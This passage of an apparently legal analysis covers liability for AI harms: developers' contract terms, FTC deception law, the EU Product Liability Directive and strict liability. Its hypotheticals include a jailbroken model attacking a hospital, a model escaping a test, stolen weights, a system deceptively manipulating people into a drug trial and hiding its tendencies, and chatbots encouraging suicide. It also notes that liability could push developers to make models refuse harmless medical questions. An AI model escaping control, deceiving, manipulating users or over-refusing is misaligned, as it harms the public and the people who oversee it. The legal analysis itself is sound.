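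The leading example for online software is less encouraging for customers. Marquette University used a grant application program hosted by its supplier, Kuali. A bug counted some entries twice, pushing the application's budget above the $3.75 million maximum, and the government rejected it. Marquette had submitted the application only hours before the deadline, too late to correct the error. The university sued for nearly $4.5 million.

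In *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc.* (2022), Magistrate Judge William Duffin of the federal district court in eastern Wisconsin considered whether the contract was mainly for goods or services. The software was central to the deal, but Kuali also offered a free version that Marquette could have run itself with the necessary staff and equipment. Duffin concluded that the university was paying more than $37,000 a year mainly for hosting and maintenance, which are services, so the Uniform Commercial Code did not apply. The contract limited the warranty remedy to cancellation and a refund of prepaid fees, and Marquette was still using the program.

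Classifying the contract as one for services did help Marquette argue negligence, because Wisconsin's economic loss rule does not apply to service contracts. But the contract also excluded lost revenue "in contract or tort", and Duffin enforced that clause too.

Access to a model like the importer's resembles Kuali's service, since the developer runs the software on its own servers and transfers nothing to the customer. But the importer has a stronger argument than Kuali's customer, because nobody can get a closed model for free, so part of the fee must be for the model itself and not only for running it. Duffin's reasoning fits much better when a company charges customers to run an open-weight model, because they could download the same model without paying. A customer that buys a license to install a model on its own computers is closer to the buyer of PC TuneUp.

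Under the 2022 amendments to the Code, Elvy explains, the warranty rules cover the goods in a deal that combines goods with services, even if services make up most of it. This would help someone who buys a robot with a model inside, but not the importer, whose deal includes no physical goods. In states without the amendments, courts still have to decide whether goods or services predominate. Outside the Code, a contract between businesses typically carries only the warranties written into it, according to Law360's *Mass Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services*.

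### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Both companies offer their services "as is", meaning with no warranties beyond those in the contract. The table covers their standard terms for customers in the United States, though large customers may negotiate better ones. It draws on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

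| | OpenAI, consumers | OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Anthropic, consumers | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of quality | None | The service will broadly match its documentation | None | None |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions for security and confidentiality breaches | Excluded, along with direct losses | Excluded |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
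| Legal claims the developer will cover | None | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property |
| Promise to protect prompts | None | Listed security measures and reasonable protection | None | Reasonable care |

OpenAI replaced its business agreement in January 2026 but kept the same exceptions to the liability cap, which do not include security breaches, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

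Developers' promises to cover legal claims, called indemnities, are narrow. If a publisher sues a business customer for copyright infringement over the model's output, the developer will generally defend the customer and pay the damages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers this for output that is merely wrong. Customers also indemnify developers. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a business must cover outsiders' claims related to its prompts or outputs. An accountant who used the model for a client's tax return could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal bills if the client sued OpenAI. Anthropic requires business customers to cover less, mainly claims about their prompts and prohibited uses, but its consumer terms require individuals to cover claims arising from any use of the service.

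Both companies also make customers responsible for checking outputs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that output from its financial products may be inaccurate and leave the user responsible for decisions based on it. They also make users responsible for purchases that an agent makes on their behalf. Under these terms, a customer whose agent bought 31 dollars' worth of unwanted eggs would be responsible for the bill.

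### Wrong tax figures and leaked prompts

The importer's model applies a deduction that Congress has repealed, and the company underpays its tax by $200,000. It owed that money anyway, so its loss is only the 20 percent penalty of $40,000 and the $20,000 that accountants charge to correct the returns.

Six months later, the developer accidentally leaves a database of customers' prompts open to the internet. A competitor finds the importer's supplier prices there and wins a contract that would have brought the importer $400,000 in profit. The importer also spends $30,000 on lawyers and on notifying people whose details were in the prompts.

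| Loss | Claim | Under Anthropic's business terms | Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 from the tax error | Breach of warranty | No warranty of accuracy, and implied warranties disclaimed | Possible only if the service departed from its documentation |
| $30,000 to respond to the leak | Breach of the duty to protect prompts | Recoverable up to the cap, if the developer was careless | Recoverable up to the cap, if OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality promises |
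| $400,000 in lost profit | Breach of the duty to protect prompts | Excluded | Not excluded, but subject to the same cap |

The tax claim is weak under either contract. Technical documentation describes how to send requests and what kinds of response come back, and is unlikely to promise correct tax advice. Even if it did, a court would probably treat the penalty as an indirect loss and award at most some of the fees. Suing for negligence would not avoid the liability limits. Anthropic's limits expressly cover negligence and product liability claims, and the clause that defeated Marquette worked the same way.

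The importer has a real claim over the leak for breach of a specific promise, so it does not matter whether access to the model counts as goods. Anthropic treats prompts as confidential information and promises to protect them with at least reasonable care. OpenAI's agreement also commits it to following a separate document, its *Security Measures*, which includes limiting employees' access to what their jobs require. If the database was open because OpenAI had skipped one of the listed measures, the importer could prove a breach without arguing about what reasonable care requires.

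Both contracts cap liability at a year's fees, so the importer can recover at most $24,000 of its $430,000 loss from the leak. OpenAI's exception for security breaches lets the importer claim lost profit, but that doesn't increase its recovery, because the $30,000 response cost already exceeds the cap. The exception helps only customers whose direct losses are smaller than their annual fees. To get past the cap in OpenAI's terms, the importer would have to prove gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, or willful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no exception for either, but California law governs both contracts, and section 1668 of its Civil Code voids clauses that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury.

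Developers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability for the tax loss. They cannot know what a customer will do with an answer, the importer could have had an accountant check the return, and unlimited liability would raise the price for everybody. The argument for capping liability for the leak is much weaker. The importer had no way to inspect the developer's servers, and a company that holds thousands of customers' prompts is in the best position to prevent a leak and insure against it. OpenAI's agreement partly reflects this difference, but the cap removes most of the benefit.

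None of these promises concern model weights. If a thief copied the weights but not the prompts, the importer would have lost nothing and would have no claim.

### When consumer law overrides the terms

Businesses are largely bound by what they sign. Consumers have more protection, but in the United States some of it does not cover online services. Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim all the implied ones, according to the legal website Terms.Law. But the act covers only tangible products, so it would apply to a talking toy but not to a chatbot subscription.

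A merchantability claim can fail even for a toy if the fault is in its online service. After hackers stole data from VTech, which made toys with online features, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed such a claim in 2017 because the defect was in the service. Elvy would apply the Code to any software and services that a device needs to work. Her proposal is sensible for toys and doorbell cameras, whose buyers reasonably see the device and its online service as one product, but it requires a physical device.

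Under the Uniform Commercial Code, courts presume that a clause limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. A family suing over a death could use this rule against a $100 cap on damages if the court treated the chatbot as goods. Otherwise, the family could ask the court to apply the rule by analogy.

European consumers are in a better position. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promise "reasonable skill and care", acknowledge the legal guarantee under European consumer law, and let customers sue in their local courts. They set no liability cap for private users, but an addendum applies the cap of 12 months' fees or $100 to anyone who uses the service for business. A person in Lyon is therefore better protected when she asks ChatGPT about her own taxes than when she asks about her shop's.

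### People without a contract

The hospital cannot enforce any of these promises, because it has no contract with the developer. Lawyers call this a lack of privity, and it can block claims even by people who bought the product. Elvy notes that a buyer generally cannot recover purely financial loss from a manufacturer that sold through someone else, although some courts make exceptions. Nippon Life, the insurer that blames ChatGPT for a stream of meritless litigation, was not the customer, and the claims Epstein Becker Green lists are in tort rather than warranty.

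This limit on warranty is easier to justify for some losses than for others. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car with a patient who does not know that a hospital is using AI. The driver can compare products, read the terms and decide whether the price is worth the risk. The patient cannot, so a contract between the hospital and the developer is a poor basis for deciding the patient's compensation.

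Having no contract with the developer can also help a plaintiff. The hospital never agreed to a cap, to arbitration or to an "as is" clause, so it can sue in negligence for its full damages, though it must prove the claim. People named in the importer's leaked prompts have no contract with the developer either. They could not enforce the developer's promise to the importer, but they might argue that the developer owed them a duty of care, as UPMC's employees argued against UPMC after their records were stolen.

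### Security claims made to the public

Developers also make promises outside their contracts, in privacy policies, safety frameworks and announcements. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, its privacy policy is not part of the agreement, so a customer would have trouble suing for breach of the policy. A false statement in the policy could still be illegal under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can enforce Section 5, so customers cannot sue under it.

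In November 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of misleading users about security. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a meeting decode it. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to its customers' meetings, and it protected some meetings with weaker encryption than it had promised. The FTC's case rested on the deceptive claim itself, so it did not have to show that anyone had listened in or that any user had lost money. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to run a security program with regular outside assessments. It paid no fine or compensation, and two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did nothing for users.

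A developer that advertised encrypted storage for prompts and left them in a readable database would be in much the same position as Zoom. The "as is" clause in its terms would be a poor defense, since the FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading headline claim. The importer would still get nothing from an FTC order like Zoom's, though the investigation might produce evidence that the importer could use in its contract claim.

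False claims about the security of model weights are harder to fit into this law, because a statement is deceptive only if it is likely to affect consumers' choices. People choosing a chatbot care who can read their conversations, but few ask whether the company requires two employees to approve a copy of the weights. The FTC could argue that a company's reputation for safety attracts customers and that specific security claims, such as Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4, are part of that reputation. California's suit over the escape of an OpenAI model includes deception claims under state law.

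## Product liability for insecure AI in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) forbids contract clauses that limit a developer's liability for injuries from a defective product, so a $100 cap would have no effect in a suit over a death. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps the earlier law's central rule that the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. The 27 member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026.

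### Software, information and damage

The directive avoids the American dispute over whether software is a product or a service by defining products to include software. The preamble covers software whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It lists AI systems among its examples and treats their providers as manufacturers. A company that supplies a model for someone else's app can be liable as the maker of a defective component, which is similar to the theory Judge Conway found plausible against Google.

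Information, however, is not a product, and the preamble gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, holding that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong answer to that column. But a person wrote the column, whereas a chatbot's software composes its answer as it runs, and the preamble recognizes that software can cause damage "through its execution". The comparison fits a single wrong fact better than a recurring behavior, such as agreeing with suicidal users.

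Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, so a user who developed a diagnosed psychosis because of a chatbot could sue without any bodily injury. It also covers property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used at work. Claimants can recover the resulting financial losses, such as funeral costs and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

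Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim under the directive. The furniture importer would therefore recover nothing for its wrong tax figure or leaked prompts. People whose personal details were in the prompts could still seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

### Which products, and in which countries

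The original text of the new Product Liability Directive covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December". Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone later.

Companies often update their chatbots, so lawyers will argue over which ones count as old. Under the preamble, a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product from the date of the update. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and increases or alters the danger. Giving an existing chatbot a much more capable model might qualify, but a small safety fix would not.

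By August 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October, and two days later Latvia's parliament passed a law that expressly covers AI systems, as the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu* reports. Sweden will probably be late, because the bill before its parliament in November proposed a start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)). *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, counted 13 states in early November that had reported no significant progress, including France and Spain. As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

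The delay matters to claimants because EU law generally does not let people enforce a directive against a private company. Courts in countries that have not yet adopted the directive into national law would have to interpret the old law in line with it as far as the wording allows. For a time, a family in Berlin may therefore have a better claim than a family in Paris over the same chatbot.

Northern Ireland must still adopt the new EU rules under a post-Brexit agreement. For the rest of the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products. It expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

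### Security as part of a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large can rightly expect. This test resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the victim need not be a user, so the European test would suit a case like *First County Bank*. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and courts must consider foreseeable misuse, such as careless behavior by children. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm caused by that behavior.

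Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and a vulnerability alone can make a product defective. Courts presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. They have not yet decided whether the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act is such a rule.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update that the owner failed to install. The developer of an online model cannot use that exception, because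 it runs the model itself. If researchers publish a jailbreak in March and the developer has not fixed it by June, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model seemed safe when it launched in January.

A separate defense covers defects that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed. Developers could hardly use it for jailbreaks in general, which are well known in the field, but they might use it for a kind of behavior that no existing test could detect. Finland does not allow this defense.

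Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A European manufacturer of a defective product could not use a hacker's crime as a defense the way Avis used the car thief's in Georgia.

The family of the patient who died of an overdose at the hospital would find it easiest to sue the company that made the infusion pumps. If the pumps accepted new control software without checking who had sent it, they were probably defective, and the attack would not excuse the manufacturer.

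Suing the developer of the jailbroken model is harder, because the family must show that the model was defective. They could argue that the public expects a commercial model to refuse to attack a hospital. The developer would reply that a product is not defective merely because a criminal can misuse it, just as a kitchen knife is not defective merely because a murderer can use it. The preamble's examples of foreseeable misuse involve lapses of concentration and children, which are very different from a criminal posing as a security tester. But the directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product. A developer that advertised strong safeguards and supplied weak ones would struggle to defend itself. If its safeguards were as good as any other developer's, the family would probably lose.

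### Evidence about an opaque model

Claimants in many European countries have had little access to a defendant's files. Under the directive, anyone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. An order can also require the defendant to compile information it already has into new documents, such as a summary of its tests on conversations about self-harm.

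The directive also lets courts presume parts of the case, though the defendant may rebut every presumption.

| The claimant shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
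| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causation is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The last presumption is the most useful against an AI developer. Suppose a boy in Berlin kills himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot that agreed his reasons for dying were good. His parents' chat logs make the claim plausible, and the court orders the developer to disclose its safety tests. The tests may still not explain why the model answered as it did, since nobody can reliably trace such an answer to particular weights. Under the preamble, claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics or why these make causation hard to prove. The parents could instead have an expert repeat similar conversations with the model many times. If it often encouraged suicide, a defect would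 be likely, and the developer would have to rebut the presumption. The developer could still argue that the boy would have died anyway.

How much this helps claimants depends on the usual standard of proof. Accepting that a defect is "likely" would be a large concession for courts that normally demand a high degree of probability. American civil juries already decide on what is more likely than not, so the same rule would change much less in the United States. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessively" from their versions, which would help claimants further. Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary this threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether they can.

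In April 2026, the German parliament heard conflicting advice on the disclosure of evidence (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). Julian Kulaga, of the German chambers of commerce, wanted better protection for companies' trade secrets. Felix Methmann, of the national consumer federation, wanted victims to have a right to evidence before they sue. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little need for such a right, because companies expecting a court order would have reason to show their evidence early to deter hopeless suits.

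Germany's final act went further than the government's draft, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Courts can now order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and regulators, although Wagner had doubted that a national legislature could add such a rule. Third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption of a defect. The act also allows an independent expert to examine source code or training data, with the other side's access limited to its lawyers.

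If the law requires a product to keep logs and it cannot, the court presumes a defect. Where the law does not require logs, a developer that kept none has little to disclose.

### Stolen and unreleased models

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means the first commercial supply in the EU, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has yet placed on the market. The preamble adds that a manufacturer should not be liable for a product that someone else removed from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. If a thief copies an unreleased model from a server in California and uses it to attack a hospital in Lyon, the developer has a strong defense even if its security was careless.

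The defense is weaker if the developer had already used the model internally in Europe. The directive treats a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so engineers in a Paris office who used the model for their daily work may have put it into service. The preamble's examples of products put into service are lifts, machinery and medical devices, and a court might hesitate to add an internal research tool. Giving a copy to a European testing organization raises a similar problem, because supplying a product for free still counts if it is part of a commercial activity.

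Even without this defense, the claimant would still have to show that the model was defective. Cybersecurity in the directive means the security of the product, so a badly guarded server is not a defect in the model. A patient's family could argue that the model's safeguards were too easy to remove. The developer would answer that the thief made the dangerous version, since anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The same answer would probably protect a developer whose model was already on sale online when the thief took the weights, since the developer no longer controlled the stolen copy.

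### Published models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a small model for anyone to use is exempt. If a company builds that model into a paid medical app, the company is liable for the model's defects and the student is not. The exemption protects the kind of hobbyists whose liability in the United States worries Ramakrishnan.

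Large companies that publish weights cannot be sure of the exemption. The software must come with openly shared source code and a license that lets anyone run, change and redistribute it, but some open-weight licenses restrict use. The supply must also be non-commercial. It is commercial if the company charges for the software, or asks for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether supply is commercial when a company gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. A court could reasonably decide that it is, because the directive also covers free products.

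A developer might also argue that weights are information, like the "mere source code" that the preamble excludes. That argument is weak when the weights come with the code needed to run them, since the user then receives working software. Publishing the weights still limits the developer's duty to update, because the developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

### Losses to businesses

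The hospital recovers nothing under the directive because it is not a natural person (a human being), its pumps are professional equipment, and its lost income does not follow from any damage the directive covers. A self-employed physiotherapist is a natural person but could not claim for damage to a treatment machine used only at work. Corruption of patient files would not count as damage either, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes.

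These limits keep the law focused on consumer safety, and businesses can often insure themselves or negotiate contracts. But the hospital had no contract with the developer, so it has to seek compensation for its losses under national law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national negligence law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, meant to help people prove carelessness involving AI. National law would still have decided what counts as carelessness. Unlike product liability, the proposal would have covered claims by businesses and every kind of loss that national law recognizes.

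The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. It would also have let courts presume that carelessness caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the carelessness and showed that the output caused the damage, and if it was reasonably likely that the carelessness had influenced the output. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

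The proposal would have helped the hospital most after a jailbreak, because weak safeguards plainly influence what the model does. It was poorly suited to a theft of the model, because poor server security affects who controls the model, not what it writes. The disclosure rule would also often not have covered general-purpose models. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 amid worries about overregulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* by the Maltese lawyer Paul Micallef Grimaud (2026).

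Fault-based claims therefore remain governed by national law. Section 823 of the German Civil Code makes people liable for carelessly injuring someone's life, body, health or property, and German courts expect anyone who creates or controls a source of danger to take reasonable precautions. The hospital could use this rule to claim for its destroyed pumps and the resulting loss of income, but the rehabilitation clinic, which lost only referrals, probably could not. The clinic would have a stronger claim under French law, because Articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code cover any loss that a person's fault directly causes, including purely financial loss.

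In both countries the hospital would have to prove its case without the product liability directive's presumptions. Outside the directive, German civil procedure gives only specific, limited rights to disclosure, according to A&O Shearman. A court can order a party to produce documents that the other side has referred to, but a hospital would have difficulty referring to access logs it does not know exist.

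## Strict liability for dangerous AI activities

If an AI model escapes from a test despite its developer's reasonable care and damages a hospital, the hospital cannot recover under negligence or American product liability law. It would need the strict liability that American law applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and crop dusting. Several legal scholars want courts or legislatures to extend this liability to the most capable AI models.

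### Two tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

Section 520 of the second *Restatement* gives judges six factors to weigh. The law professor Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies all of them to AI:

1. The activity carries a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings.
2. Any harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
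4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the third *Restatement* has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving is in common usage, so an injured pedestrian has to prove that the driver was careless.

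Weil thinks that AI developers clearly meet the common-usage condition, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and expects the real dispute to be about the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that more and more developers, including foreign ones, will soon have models with dangerous abilities. The official comments on section 20 are also a problem for Weil's view, because they treat supplying electricity as common usage even where a single company does it, since most buildings are connected to its wires. A developer could say much the same about a popular chatbot. The hospital should therefore define the activity narrowly, as testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, which few companies do and which has no connection to the public.

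Both tests are about physical harm. Porcaro (2026) concedes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that this is an obstacle for cyberattack victims, who mostly lose money or data. The hospital can show physical harm from the dead patient and the ruined pumps, but a company that lost only files would need a court to extend the doctrine beyond physical harm.

### Reservoirs, explosives and tigers

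The American doctrine grew out of the 1868 English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*. A mill owner's contractors built a reservoir without sealing some old mine shafts under the site, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule in that case, people who bring onto their land something likely to cause harm if it escapes are liable for the harm its escape causes, even if they took care to contain it.

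An escaped model closely fits that rule, but a stolen one does not, because English courts excuse the owner when a stranger caused the escape. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), the leaseholder of a building was not liable after an unknown person blocked an upstairs washbasin and left the tap running, and the water damaged a tenant's stock below. The excuse fails if the defendant should have foreseen the stranger's act and guarded against it, so a developer that relied on this excuse would still have to defend its security.

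In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and damaged buildings two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable and refused to treat the crime as a superseding cause. The case is a better precedent for someone harmed by stolen model weights than anything in English law. But the explosion happened at the store, whereas someone who copies model weights takes them elsewhere and may not use them for years. Section 522 of the second *Restatement* keeps strict liability in place when another person's innocent, negligent or reckless act sets off the harm, but does not mention deliberate crimes, which leaves open whether strict liability covers them.

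A tiger's keeper is liable if the tiger escapes and mauls someone, however strong the cage was. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, proposes similar rules for frontier AI companies. The comparison fits a model's escape, because an escaped tiger and an escaped model both do damage that nobody told them to do. It fits the developer's business as a whole less well, because a private tiger, unlike AI, benefits hardly anyone but its keeper.

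### The case for extending the rule

Weil's main argument is that negligence is hard to prove. To win a negligence claim, the hospital must establish what reasonable care in training, testing and containing a frontier model requires, and then show that the developer fell short. Developers cannot verify that a model is safe, and they hold most of the evidence. In Weil's view, OpenAI's precautions before the escape of July 2026 were not obviously careless, yet they failed. He thinks strict liability exists for the risk that remains despite such precautions.

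Weil also argues that negligence law examines how people do things and seldom whether they should do them at all. In his example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have trained its model.

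Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence law. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that a club should not play on a ground at all if it cannot do so without substantial risk. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan found, each AI developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's behavior was impossible to prevent.

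He is probably right about released models, since a jury would have little sympathy for a company that sold a chatbot it knew it could not control. Weil's argument is stronger for internal tests, because a developer can plausibly say that a careful company has to test its models for dangerous abilities, and that it was doing so when the test went wrong.

Porcaro would apply strict liability to both the testing and the use of advanced models, so that judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. His rule might make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, which would let a victim collect the full amount from either. This would help the hospital after a jailbreak, because the criminal may have no money. But if a model caused damage while doing legitimate work for a small accounting firm, the firm could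 have to pay for damage it could not have prevented.

Henson compares AI to nuclear power, whose creators also knew that it could do enormous harm without fully understanding how. Her worked example, a program that favored White patients over Black ones when selecting patients for extra medical care, is much less dramatic. She says the program arguably meets the six-factor test, but she would also delete the factors on common usage and place because they suit AI badly. Without the common-usage factor, the test would seem to cover cars too, since they remain dangerous even when everyone drives well. Her nuclear comparison better supports a rule limited to catastrophes.

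In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model state bill with such a limit. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which removes the argument about common usage. Developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. They could not argue that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to make business customers cover their liability. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute makes the same point as Weil, that victims cannot prove what they have no way to observe.

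The hospital's losses are far below these thresholds, so it could use the act only by persuading a court that closing its operating rooms for two weeks was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. To avoid such claims, the developer might make the model worse at teaching everyone.

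The same pressure would affect individual answers. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about medicine doses for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse many harmless questions from parents and patients. Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if giving the information was unjustified, so its interest would stay closer to the public's.

Weil and the economist Steven Shavell reply that governments can subsidize activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers a question about doses, because the developer would still save money by refusing. The subsidy would have to reward particular abilities in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to write one. Weil also argues that liability slows AI development only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when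 society should want it to slow down. This is true only if the developer can charge for most of the benefits, and it cannot charge everyone who gains from a better programmer or a healthier patient.

The objection is much weaker for stolen weights, because outsiders gain nothing when a developer guards its servers badly. A developer liable for thefts might charge more for its service, but it would have no reason to make its model refuse medical questions.

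### Dangerous abilities and dangerous sales

Limiting strict liability to models with abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid the examples about teaching and medicine, but a court would then have to define those abilities. Ramakrishnan starts with a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, and assumes for the sake of argument that this ability qualifies. He then asks whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code also qualifies, or in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause and how strong a reason the developer needs for releasing them, and a jury already weighs both in a negligence case.

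Which activities count as dangerous could also change. Once many models can find security flaws, publishing another such model may help the people who fix flaws more than the people who exploit them. The model bill avoids some of this problem because it makes liability depend on how much harm an AI model actually does, but it does not cover smaller disasters, including the hospital's.

Courts also generally refuse to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. On this view, a developer that publishes weights looks much like a gun maker. After a jailbreak, the hospital can reply that the developer was still running the model on its own servers. That makes the developer more like a blasting contractor who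 accepted a criminal's order than a shop that sold him dynamite. Ramakrishnan's point about sellers has little force when a model escapes while the developer is using it or is stolen while the developer is storing it.

### A developer that cannot pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programs for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the price of each program plus the remaining risk multiplied by the amount at stake. The last column extends his example to a developer whose assets and insurance together could pay $50 billion.

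| Safety program | Price | Remaining risk | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to a developer that can pay $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million | $510 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million | $300 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million | $250 million |

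Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion would choose the basic program, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to do more, because a jury might find it not liable. If a jury would accept the advanced program as reasonable, that program would cost the developer $50 million in total, compared with an expected $60 million for the basic one. But if only the comprehensive program would satisfy a jury, the developer saves money by buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps in this example, but it does not lead the developer to choose the comprehensive program.

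Weil proposes that when a model does limited damage in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should make its developer pay punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, where some of them suffer terrible side effects. Nobody intended the system to deceive people, and a more cunning one might have hidden this tendency until it could do more damage.

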